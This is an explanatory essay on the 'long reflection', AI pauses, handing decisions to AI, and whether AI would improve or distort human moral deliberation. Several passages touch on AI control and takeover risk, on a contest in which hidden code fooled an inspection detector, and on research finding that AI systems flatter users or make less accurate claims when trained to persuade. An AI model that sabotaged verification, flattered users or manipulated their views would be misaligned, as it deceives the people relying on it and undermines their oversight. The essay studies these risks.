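Amodei rejects an outright pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and thinks careful companies can build it safely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also thinks no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

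A country that pauses alone gets only as much time as its lead allows. *Stop AI Now* estimates that this might be a few months, or a few years with luck, depending on how hard China races, how far behind it is and how much it relies on copying American companies. Such a pause can't have a rule for resuming, because it ends when the rival catches up, whatever the people reflecting have concluded by then.

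Lifland agrees that the US lead is much too short, but he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down. Because the pause could be reversed, the United States would lose less if China refused to slow down.

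The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The White House later announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of an agreement to stop, but the two governments would need a channel like it to negotiate one.

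The original long reflection had this problem too, since a single country that settled the galaxy during it could have ended it for everyone. Short timelines make the problem more urgent, because countries would have to agree to stop while each still hopes to win.

### The power to enforce a halt

To enforce a halt, someone must be able to find and stop those who break it. Barnett and Scher would start with the specialised chips that developers use for frontier AI. Training a leading model today takes many thousands of them, so inspectors would have relatively few large sites to watch. They also consider how to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the algorithms that make training cheaper.

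Enforcement is likely to become more intrusive the longer a halt lasts. If chips and algorithms improve, a group could train a dangerous model on equipment that would have been too weak ten years earlier. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller data centres, or governments would have to restrict research on chips and algorithms. A five-year halt might need little more than monitoring of the largest data centres, but a halt of several centuries could need permanent surveillance of science. Whoever ran that surveillance could become the lasting power that a reflection is meant to prevent.

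Aguirre replies that his limits would need less international cooperation than people might think and would leave room for a large industry in AI and its hardware. The inspectors' power also has to be compared with the power that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it. A dictator who took over an inspection agency would gain a great deal of information, but one who took over a superintelligence might gain an army and an economy that need no human support. This is a strong argument for a halt of a few years or decades, but a much weaker one for a halt of centuries, because people would have to trust every generation of inspectors.

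### The people who would die waiting

Nick Bostrom argues in his paper that delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will certainly die of heart disease without it, rather than to Russian roulette.

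His simplest model asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it now increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to a third. The result also depends on how people value distant years. With a 3% yearly discount on future life, a simple version of the same calculation gives a limit of about 44%.

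Bostrom then considers the option of waiting while safety improves. In most cases the best delay is no more than a few years, but it is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

His figures also show how much a delay intended partly for reflection would have to achieve. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of those alive today would die in each year of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile for people alive today only if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share who die.

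| Delay | Share of today's people still alive | Needed improvement in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 95% | 5%, for example from 90% to 94.6% |
| 10 years | 78% | 28%, for example from 70% to 90% |
| 100 years | 8% | Twelvefold, for example from 8% to 97% |

By these rough calculations, which ignore discounting and the years people live while they wait, Amodei's delay of a year or two is easy to justify if it makes AI noticeably safer, but a century is almost impossible to justify. Reflection could make the future better as well as safer, but even if it doubled the quality of life after superintelligence, people alive today would gain only from a delay of up to about 28 years.

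The most important reply is that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom deliberately limits his paper to existing people. In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that choosing the best date overall would require considering other factors, including existential risk. When a reader complained in the discussion of the paper that people would use it to justify speeding up, he answered that he was not defending this standpoint as correct, only as a possible part of a fuller view. His earlier work found that even very long delays could be best for the future as a whole if they lowered existential risk. MacAskill's calculation that a million years is a tiny delay also includes future generations. The acceptable length of a reflection therefore depends more on how much people owe to those already alive than on any forecast about AI.

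People alive today also disagree about delaying superintelligence. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want it soon than people who are young and comfortable. A global dialogue about resuming development would have to include patients who will die before it reaches a decision.

Better medicine could make a long delay less harmful to people alive today. Bostrom calculates that if age-related decline were going to slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay would with current medicine. Aguirre's plan would allow medical AI to continue, which makes better medicine the most promising way to offset the harm of a long reflection. However, Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

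### An early pause or a late one

Bostrom wants the pause to come late because he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers have the finished system in front of them. He imagines safety research advancing very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slowly for a long time. In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up the earlier stage to reach this period of rapid progress sooner.

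A late pause would also suit a reflection that relied on AI, since the best advisers would be available by then. But *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers are unlikely to stop at that point. They would be motivated to believe that continuing is safe, because pausing would certainly reduce their profits while disaster would be only a possibility. Meanwhile, AI that could replace human workers would be changing the economy. Bostrom himself expects that if death rates change suddenly around then, they are more likely to rise, for example because of new bioweapons or a major war.

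People who want to do the thinking themselves have a better reason to pause early. They would know less about what superintelligence could do, but they would deliberate before millions of workers had lost their jobs and while governments still had more to gain from keeping an agreement than from breaking it. Another reason to stop early is Dai's argument that unsolved philosophical problems make AI alignment harder than many researchers think. If he is right, engineers need answers to some of these problems before they build superintelligence.

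## The case for dropping the idea

The revisions all assume that people should think carefully together before taking steps they cannot undo, and that someone can arrange this. Some critics reject the second assumption, and a few reject both. Many of their objections predate the current worry about short timelines, so they are a test of whether the revisions fixed the original idea or only sped it up.

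### A regime that might never end

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, called the proposal "spectacularly bad". His argument, which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes at length, starts with the many small, correlated choices people make, which within a few decades add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Nobody voted to build cities around the car, for example, but undoing that now would mean rebuilding the suburbs.

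Preventing this kind of change for centuries would require a world body to oversee almost everything people do. Preventing nuclear wars, asteroid strikes and pandemics takes much less control, because these are exceptional events. Hanson thinks anything strong enough to hold back ordinary change would deserve the name "world government".

Such a regime would also change the people living under it. After generations in a static world devoted to discussing values, many would come to see that world as the proper one. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, which would be the kind of lock-in the period was meant to prevent. Under a four-fifths rule, just over a fifth of voters would be enough, and after centuries of habit they would be easy to find.

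Hanson attacks a broader ban than MacAskill and Ord wanted, since they meant to rule out only steps that might be enormous mistakes. By 2026 even a defence of the idea, *For A Deep Reflection*, conceded that freezing progress for 1,000 years "isn't tenable". But Hanson's account of change is still a problem for a narrow ban. People might gradually come to prefer AI companions to friends, or most parents who can afford it might start choosing their children's genes. No single step would be dramatic enough to forbid, yet the result might be very hard to reverse. Preventing this kind of gradual change would take a broader ban, which would need the world government.

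Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Protecting options fits those limits, because it relies on mostly temporary rules about a few things, such as claims on other star systems. A halt to advanced AI for several years also fits, but one lasting centuries does not.

A short reflection would leave nobody time to get used to a static world, but it avoids Hanson's objection only if technology also slows down. If AI packs a century of change into a decade, three years of reflection would contain about thirty years' worth of ordinary change, which is enough for the drift Hanson describes.

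Viatopia avoids most of the problem because it does not require a freeze. But MacAskill wants it to be hard to overturn, and whoever maintains that stability could become attached to it in the way Hanson fears.

In the forum discussion of Hanson's post, one reader argued that Hanson's own alternative was worse. The reader would have preferred even an endless reflection to extinction or to unrestrained competition among emulations of human brains, which run the economy in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Another reader thought Hanson did not want to steer the future by present human values. Someone who appears to be Hanson disagreed. He wrote that the world of the book contains a great deal that he values, probably more than today's world does, and that he doubted whether the constraints people would impose after a long reflection would improve it.

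The revisions can't answer that doubt, because they all assume that thinking first leads to better choices. *For A Deep Reflection* replies that anyone who expects no benefit from more reflection should probably want less of it than there is now, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This is a good answer to someone who distrusts careful thought in general, but Hanson could consistently want more thinking by individuals and less by a central body with the power to enforce its conclusions.

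### Choices that come too early

Stocker argued in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a year before Hanson, that people cannot reach safety without first making the choices that the reflection is supposed to examine. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a global government or a single dominant power. MacAskill imagined that the people reflecting might have enhanced their intelligence, but whether people should alter themselves is one of the main questions they would have to settle. Keeping 500 generations committed to the project might require much longer lives, which raises the same question.

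The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* concludes from Stocker and Hanson that if lowering existential risk and keeping options open conflict throughout, it may not make sense to describe them as successive stages.

That conclusion is already compatible with viatopia, because a society can approach viatopia by degrees, and with protecting options, because that allows a few early commitments. A long halt to AI removes one danger but requires a new enforcement body, and creating one is the kind of early choice Stocker had in mind.

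Stocker had also considered a compressed reflection. He cited estimates that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. If moral answers came from computing power alone, a machine might find them within days. He objected that somebody would have to build the machine first, and that the world could start down a path to dystopia in the meantime. The same objection applies to a compressed reflection now, unless rules that keep options open are already in place.

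Compression is a much better answer to Stocker's other worry, that somebody would break the agreement. The first group to reach the stars could gain so much that a selfish actor would not wait. Once others expected this, they would have less reason to wait. People who are certain of their values might also leave, because they expect to learn nothing from the debate, and others may join in good faith but leave when it goes against them.

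Suppose ten powers can break the agreement, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it in any given year.

| Length of the reflection | Chance that all ten keep to it |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 74% |
| 10 years | 37% |
| 100 years | about 1 in 23,000 |

These figures treat the ten decisions as independent. If suspicion spreads, as Stocker's argument implies, they are not independent and the real chances are worse. Inspections and penalties would improve the chances, but penalties harsh enough to restrain ten powers for a century might frighten people out of debating openly.

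A short reflection is also fairer to those who live through it. Stocker quotes Alexander Herzen, the nineteenth-century Russian radical, who objected to turning living people into pillars that hold up a floor for others to dance on. Most people would live to see the result of a three-year reflection, while nearly everyone who took part in a ten-thousand-year one would die before it ended.

### Thinking cut off from the world

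Even if people could sustain a long reflection, it might make them worse at thinking. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argued that people reason well partly because they suffer when they don't. A tribe that deceives itself too much can no longer hunt. Armies with false beliefs lose wars, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. If a reflection removed war, growth and expansion, ideas would still compete, but they would spread because they were fun to believe, made their believers look good or stigmatised those who disagreed.

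Universities are supposed to seek the truth, but Larks thinks they have been less able than businesses to resist fashionable ideas that do not serve that purpose, because a scholar's career depends on the opinion of other scholars. Ending growth would make this worse, because people could get richer only at each other's expense. Having already chosen the conclusion, they would put their effort into moral arguments for why they deserved a larger share.

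One reply is that war and trade test beliefs about facts, and an army can win with terrible values. Larks accepts the distinction but thinks that engineering and commerce train habits that carry over to ethics, such as following an argument to its end. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Larks's historical example is isolationist Japan, which Larks believes produced no great advance. But Japanese mathematicians of that period did original work, including an early theory of determinants. One country could not settle the question anyway, and competition has also rewarded slavery and conquest.

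MacAskill had suggested a different check on moral ideas, letting people move freely and seeing which societies they chose. Larks objects that a society with no children could offer a slightly happier life and fill itself with immigrants from a society with many. It would then look better, even though it depended on the other society to exist. MacAskill also considered limiting any country's population so that none could dominate. Larks thinks the United States and its allies might already be strong enough to conquer the world, in which case they would have to stop immigration at once and the evidence from migration would disappear.

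Larks concludes that reflection should happen during economic growth and space settlement, rather than before them. Several revisions of the idea also allow growth during reflection. Viatopia includes abundance and trade, and neither protecting options nor Aguirre's limits on AI would stop firms from competing. The objection about migration does affect viatopia, because some versions of viatopia rely on people choosing between societies.

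Settling space during the reflection is harder to justify. News from a colony many light years away would arrive too late to help anyone correct their mistakes, and if star systems are easy to defend, nobody could reverse a bad settlement.

Of the revisions, compression is the one to which Larks's worry most applies. If AI systems did ten thousand years of thinking in ten years, they would have only ten years of events to check it against. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argued that each step of reasoning may contain an error, so more steps without a test make a serious mistake more likely. Finnveden's tests on questions with known answers would help mainly with facts.

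In a comment on Larks's post, Lukas Gloor added that the conditions under which people reflect, including calm ones, help to determine what they conclude. Without rivals to impress, people might reflect more honestly, or they might adopt values they could never live by in ordinary life. He also pointed out that many people commit to a cause because they are desperate about the state of the world. Someone who grows up alongside factory farms may devote her life to ending cruelty, when in a world without them she might regard cruelty as one topic among many. Gloor considers this effect neither good nor bad in itself.

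A reflection during an AI crisis would have the opposite bias, because urgent causes would be everywhere. Delay would reduce the pressure, but Gloor warns that a very long, open-ended reflection could be so alienating that people would lock in some set of values just to end it.

### Competition may decide first

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who works on reducing suffering, doubts that anyone could start a long reflection. In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, he suggests that the plan may rest on an "illusion of control". He expects civilisation to follow its immediate interests, and adds that malevolent people could hijack a reflection even if one began. Effort spent on bringing one about therefore takes away from more urgent work, such as avoiding the worst outcomes.

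Vinding still wants people to reflect, and objects mainly to waiting for a better time. He recommends that people who devote their careers to doing good spend at least a year studying fundamental values, which is less than 3% of a forty-year career. He argues that a few specialists can't do all of this for everyone, because people who rely on specialists must still judge whom to trust and understand what the specialists found.

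This objection applies to any revision that leaves the hard questions for later. Protecting options does so deliberately, and so does a halt used only for AI safety work. Forethought's advice to start collecting human judgements and building tools now is much closer to what Vinding wants. His advice would also be worth following even if every revision failed, because people can follow it without an organised reflection.

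Vinding asserts that civilisation follows its immediate interests. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, explains how this could continue. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, but no one could refuse farming on behalf of humanity.

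Digital minds might repeat this much faster. If they could copy and modify themselves, the ones that worked hardest would spread, and they might gradually lose any trait that did not help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose consciousness itself.

People now make choices that should put them at a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi thinks this freedom may not last. It depends on wealth far above subsistence, which population growth could use up once the economy stops growing. It also depends on fast technological change, because each new technology arrives before competition has selected the institutions that work best with the last one.

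He sees three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that pay but do harm. States could coordinate closely without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. If nothing else would work, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

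Suppose someone puts these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50%. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 21%, or about 17% after allowing for a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. To bring the bound below 1%, she would have to give each safeguard about a 78% chance of existing even if the earlier ones do not. Assadi does not argue for particular figures, but he does argue that ruling out an evolutionary future requires a great deal of confidence about politics and technology.

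Every version of the reflection needs at least one of these conditions, or competition will decide the outcome while people are still thinking. Hanson's objection is to world government, but coordination without one is possible on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the rules themselves. Coordination among states requires promises that rivals can verify. AI might help with this, since countries could build machines together to enforce a treaty.

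But each side would have to be sure the other had not sabotaged the machine. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote innocent-looking code for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could make a detector accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. In MacAskill's scenario, two countries bound by an AI-enforced treaty would face the same danger.

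The remaining condition is a lasting advantage for defenders, which MacAskill worries is one way the future could become locked in. For Assadi, this advantage could protect a community that wanted to live by values that would lose in open competition, or one that wanted to spend ten thousand years thinking. Reflection could then happen in many places without a world body, which avoids Hanson's objection completely. However, nobody could stop a well-defended community from doing something terrible, and the first settlers would keep whatever they had seized.

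### Letting AI systems decide

If people cannot organise a reflection, they could let better minds settle the large questions for them. In late 2026 opponents began calling this view "handoverism". An Axios report citing unnamed sources linked it to people at Anthropic. Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he held it. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster or better decisions, and that people should not give up governing themselves even if the promise were true. He applied the same argument to rule by AI, which he distinguished from letting AI drive cars or design drugs, uses he often favours.

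Other senior figures in the industry reject a handover. The alignment researcher Jan Leike disavowed it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor other systems and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. He thinks the present path leads to a quick loss of control but does not know a good way to limit the pace of progress. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

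Since the people accused of handoverism deny it, the best case for the view has to be pieced together from other sources. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers, and that civilisation should wait for a better one before making decisions that affect billions of years. It describes superintelligence as assisting a plan, so it does not propose that people step aside. But someone who accepts the premise could go further and argue that if the AI reasons better than any parliament, requiring human approval adds delay and error and leaves power with people who might abuse it. Assadi adds that a civilisation in which AI systems made the most important decisions could still count as having chosen its future, provided that some group of humans had chosen the systems' goals.

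That condition brings back Stocker's problem. To hand over power well, people have to choose the system and its goals beforehand, so they face the hardest decision before the AI can help them. They could tell the AI to work out the right goals, but they would need a reason to trust its conclusions, and they might have no way to take the power back if it went wrong.

Much of the dispute becomes clearer when the thinking is separated from the decision.

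| Who does the thinking | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | Dai's pause to decide what to do about AI |
| Mostly AI | People | A compressed reflection |
| People, once | AI from then on | A constitution that AI enforces |
| AI | AI | A full handover |

Compression hands most of the thinking to AI systems and keeps the decision with people. It differs from a full handover only if people are able to refuse. A voter can reject an AI system's plan without having a better one, just as a patient can turn down an operation without knowing medicine. But in a reflection that lasted four weeks, people could check only a tiny part of the equivalent of thousands of years of argument before approving it, so their vote would be close to a formality. The faster the reflection, the closer it comes to the handover that supporters of compression say they don't want.

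A handover could also happen without anyone deciding on it. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon remarked that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that bet on machines did best, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the goal. This is Assadi's mechanism operating in companies and governments. Ministries that wait for human approval lose to those that don't, until people make few of the important decisions.

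Rules that protect options can slow the handover of power to AI, for example by requiring a human decision before AI uses force, but a country that keeps such a rule while its rivals drop it may put itself at a serious disadvantage. Viatopia offers little protection against a handover, since a society run by benevolent machines could count as a viatopia. Delaying superintelligence prevents a handover to it only while the delay lasts. If Barak's kind of control proves unworkable, the choice may be between a handover and leaving superintelligence unbuilt. People who reject both need a way to stay in charge of systems that think better than they do.

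## Whether AI would improve reflection or distort it

People can stay in charge of systems that think better than they do only if they can judge those systems' advice. That depends on whether AI can reason well about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as which future would be best, and on whether people can tell good help from manipulation. Supporters of a compressed reflection need both conditions to hold by the time superintelligence arrives. Supporters of a long delay mostly doubt that both will hold, or that anyone will know in time.

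Users who notice that an AI is reasoning badly lose little except time. But if a clever fraud would convince them as easily as an AI that reasons well, they may reach the right answer without any good reason to trust it.

### Five ways to get philosophy right

Wei Dai has worried about this for years. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He describes five ways in which a world with advanced AI might manage it:

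- People solve the important problems beforehand and program the answers into the AI.
- People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into the AI.
- The AI learns to do philosophy from people, or simulates people doing it.
- The world stops technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and reflects for thousands or millions of years, perhaps with AI help.
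- AI systems stay corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy for the future to turn out mostly well.

Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on each route, because rivals compete, countries coordinate badly and people's values are fragile. A compressed reflection would combine a pause with corrigible AI help, so it would need the world to cooperate and the AI to be good at philosophy.

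One reader replied that lists like this tend to show a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had only listed the routes people had thought of so far. He argued that if people search for an easy route for a long time and find none, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. Another reader asked whether a merely good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai accepted a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it.

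He also guessed that the work would take at least a hundred years, and thought it made little strategic difference whether it took a hundred or thousands. But the difference matters a lot for how far the work can be compressed. In the earlier speed-up example, a task that needs a hundred years of human work could take about five if people had to do 5% of it themselves. Dai's objection is therefore mainly about whether AI can do the other 95%.

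### When helpful AI damages values

In 2018 Dai described two ways in which AI could corrupt human values even if it did what its owners asked. He started from the fact that a machine learning system that classifies images well can fail on unfamiliar pictures, or on "adversarial examples", which are pictures someone has altered slightly to fool it. Dai suspects that human values have a similar weakness and work sensibly only in situations fairly close to the ones people are used to.

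An AI could cause harm by accident. Suppose a woman asks for help deciding whether to have her mind uploaded to a computer. The AI writes a thousand arguments, predicts how she would respond to each, and shows her the one she would find most convincing. There is no intent to deceive her, but the AI chose the argument for its effect on her, so its truth matters only to the extent that it makes the argument more convincing.

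The other danger is deliberate manipulation. If many people and companies have powerful AI, each gains by using it to shift other people's values in its own favour. Dai thinks attack is easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target's behaviour has changed, so AI can learn from the results. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop most moral learning.

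He also expects people with simple values to have an advantage over people with complicated values and doubts, because simple values are easier to protect and promote. This is especially bad for a reflection, which requires people to stay uncertain for as long as it lasts.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the comparison with image classifiers was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions are unreliable. He added that explicit reasoning has worked in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that they can fail together, as in wishful thinking. He thought this check might work against human persuaders most of the time, with exceptions such as cults and Nazism, but would probably fail against much stronger persuasion.

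Some people trust gut feelings more than reflection. If a grand theory calls for killing a class of people to bring about a golden age, a strong feeling that this is wrong is a useful safeguard. An AI that could argue people out of such feelings would remove that safeguard, and AI advice about values will often involve arguing people out of a feeling.

### Shah's and Christiano's replies

In the discussion of Dai's 2019 argument, Shah said he was most optimistic about corrigible AI, which he thought might "just work". Overseers who know that values can drift would tell the AI so, and a cautious system would try not to change their values by accident. If asking a question could corrupt the person answering it, the AI could hold the question back while it helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted. Shah saw deliberate manipulation as a problem of incentives, which policy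 might solve.

Dai replied that companies compete for customers, so an AI that refuses risky requests may lose them to one that doesn't. If the AI answers to the company's overseers instead, the overseers gain enormous power, which may corrupt them too. Shah agreed that this was a problem. He remained optimistic, but later removed the optimism from his newsletter item because he lacked good arguments for it.

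Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, proposed separating deliberation from competition. Aligned AI systems would earn money, defend their owners and compete on their behalf, while people thought at their own speed and changed gradually over generations. Once people knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI systems how to use what the systems had gained. This avoids the main difficulty of a pause, which is getting rivals to stop competing.

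Christiano admitted that persuasion does not fit neatly into either category, because people both learn from and manipulate each other by talking. He suggested that groups could agree on rules against manipulation or deliberate separately for a long time, but groups that separate might not trust each other when they meet again. He also worried that without competition, a community with bad habits of thought would no longer fall behind.

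In the same exchange, Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of its potential value through mistakes in deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. Dai thought the total could easily be more than half. He pointed to acquaintances who had recently come to believe conspiracy theories, while Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding becomes permanent. Neither had data that could settle the question. But even Christiano rated bad deliberation as about as important as AI alignment, and thought people invested between a tenth and a hundredth as much in it.

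His main fear was that AI would make it easy for people to commit permanently to a view they had not thought through. He would consider restricting some kinds of binding commitment, applying to individuals and communities the approach MacAskill takes to space and world government.

### Mathematics, research and moral advice

In 2024 Dai compared AI's ability to do philosophy with image generators' ability to draw hands. The generators of the time could produce beautiful landscapes but often gave people six fingers. He feared that AI's philosophy would lag behind its science and technology in the same way, and that the gap would last longer than it had with hands.

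| | Drawing hands | Mathematics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples to learn from | People can take more photographs | Software can generate and mark problems | Scarce, and mixed with much bad work |
| Known principles | Anatomy | Rules of proof | No agreed account |
| Spotting a mistake | Anyone can do it at a glance | A proof checker can do it | Experts disagree |

Image generators have since become much better at hands. AI has improved even faster at mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (2026) released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. So even in mathematics, how far people can trust the AI's work depends partly on whether something other than the AI has checked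 it.

Open-ended research has no such checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers gave similar results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the agents did best at the part a computer can test, as Dai predicts.

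Shah had given reasons to expect philosophy to keep up. He expected AI systems to develop much as humans did and so have a similar balance of abilities, and he noted that plenty of philosophical writing is online. Dai answered that scientists have experiments to correct their mistakes. He also thought companies would spend more on improving technical skill because customers pay for it. In a 2026 interview for Forethought's podcast, Dai was still discussing whether AI wisdom must lag behind AI skill in coding, mathematics and science.

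Others are more hopeful. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that people generally can't verify philosophical answers, but considers it reasonably likely that AI will do good philosophy. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, wants AI to extend human concepts such as honesty and harm to new situations in the way people would endorse after reflecting, which is different from giving correct answers. He expects AI to gain this ability largely by default, but it must also be inclined to use it. Developers could test this by comparing the AI's answers with those of people who have thought hard about the same cases, except in situations too strange for people to judge.

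The evidence on moral advice is mixed. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several leading models and a representative sample of Americans responded to moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger preference for inaction than the people did. They also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. For example, such a model might say no to someone who asks whether to report a friend's fraud, and also say no if she asks whether to keep quiet about it.

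People may not notice such flaws. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist. The participants rated the AI's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. AI advice can seem wise, but similar models contradict themselves, so this result is as much a reason for concern as for confidence. The models in both studies are now old, and their successors may be more consistent.

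Judging by what seems wise can also lead people to reject an AI's correct conclusions. An episode of Forethought's podcast discussed the danger that developers would select against moral conclusions that seem weird to people and so lock in something mediocre. Most Europeans in 1600 would have found it strange to hear that slavery is always wrong, so an AI that had learned to avoid strange conclusions would have avoided that one.

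### How far AI can move people

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Because people gave money rather than only answering a questionnaire, this is strong evidence that AI can influence behaviour, but it does not show whether the donors made better decisions.

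In a 2025 study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it to use particular strategies raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A developer who rewards an AI for persuading people may therefore get one that misinforms them, even without intending it.

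AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that answered their specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers knew which side had the evidence and told the AI to argue for it, but in a reflection on values nobody would know which side the AI should argue for.

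An AI can also distort people's thinking by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. After talking to a flattering model, people were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

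This result matters for compressing the long reflection because reflection is supposed to help people find their own mistakes. If people choose their AI advisers on the open market, many will prefer ones that tell them they are right, and companies will learn to supply such advisers.

AI has done better at helping groups agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a divisive question, the AI drafted a joint statement, and the AI revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Views also became milder in the 2025 study by Enríquez, where AI only prompted people to spell out their own arguments.

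In both cases the AI worked with views that people already held, which left it less room to steer them towards its own. But a mediator still decides what to emphasise, and it would be hard to notice if a fair-sounding statement left out one side's main concern. The groups also discussed questions that ordinary voters understand, and nobody knows whether the method would work for the rights of digital minds.

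### Proposed remedies

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. One entry, Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy and Wisdom*, argued that neither field is defined precisely enough to tell whether a piece of work has succeeded. He proposed treating philosophy largely as the search for new sets of concepts that divide an unfamiliar subject into parts people can study separately. An AI could then have a more definite goal than sounding profound, but someone would still have to judge whether the new concepts were good.

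A more modest approach is to use what existing systems do reliably. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* says that language models excel at language tasks of medium complexity and can repeat them many thousands of times. For example, an AI could sort every published argument about animal minds by its assumptions, and philosophers could check a sample of the results. This would help people navigate a debate without relying on AI to settle it.

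*ProgressGym*, by Qiu and colleagues (2024), addresses the risk that AI will lock in today's moral views. It uses nine centuries of text and 18 language models based on writing from different periods to test whether an AI can follow values as they change, predict the next change, or handle its own influence on the people whose values it is learning. The researchers tried some simple methods, and others can use the tests to measure progress, but the work did not produce an AI that improves on current morality. Predicting a change in values is also different from finding better ones. An AI that had correctly extrapolated German public opinion from 1925 to 1935 would have predicted a change for the worse.

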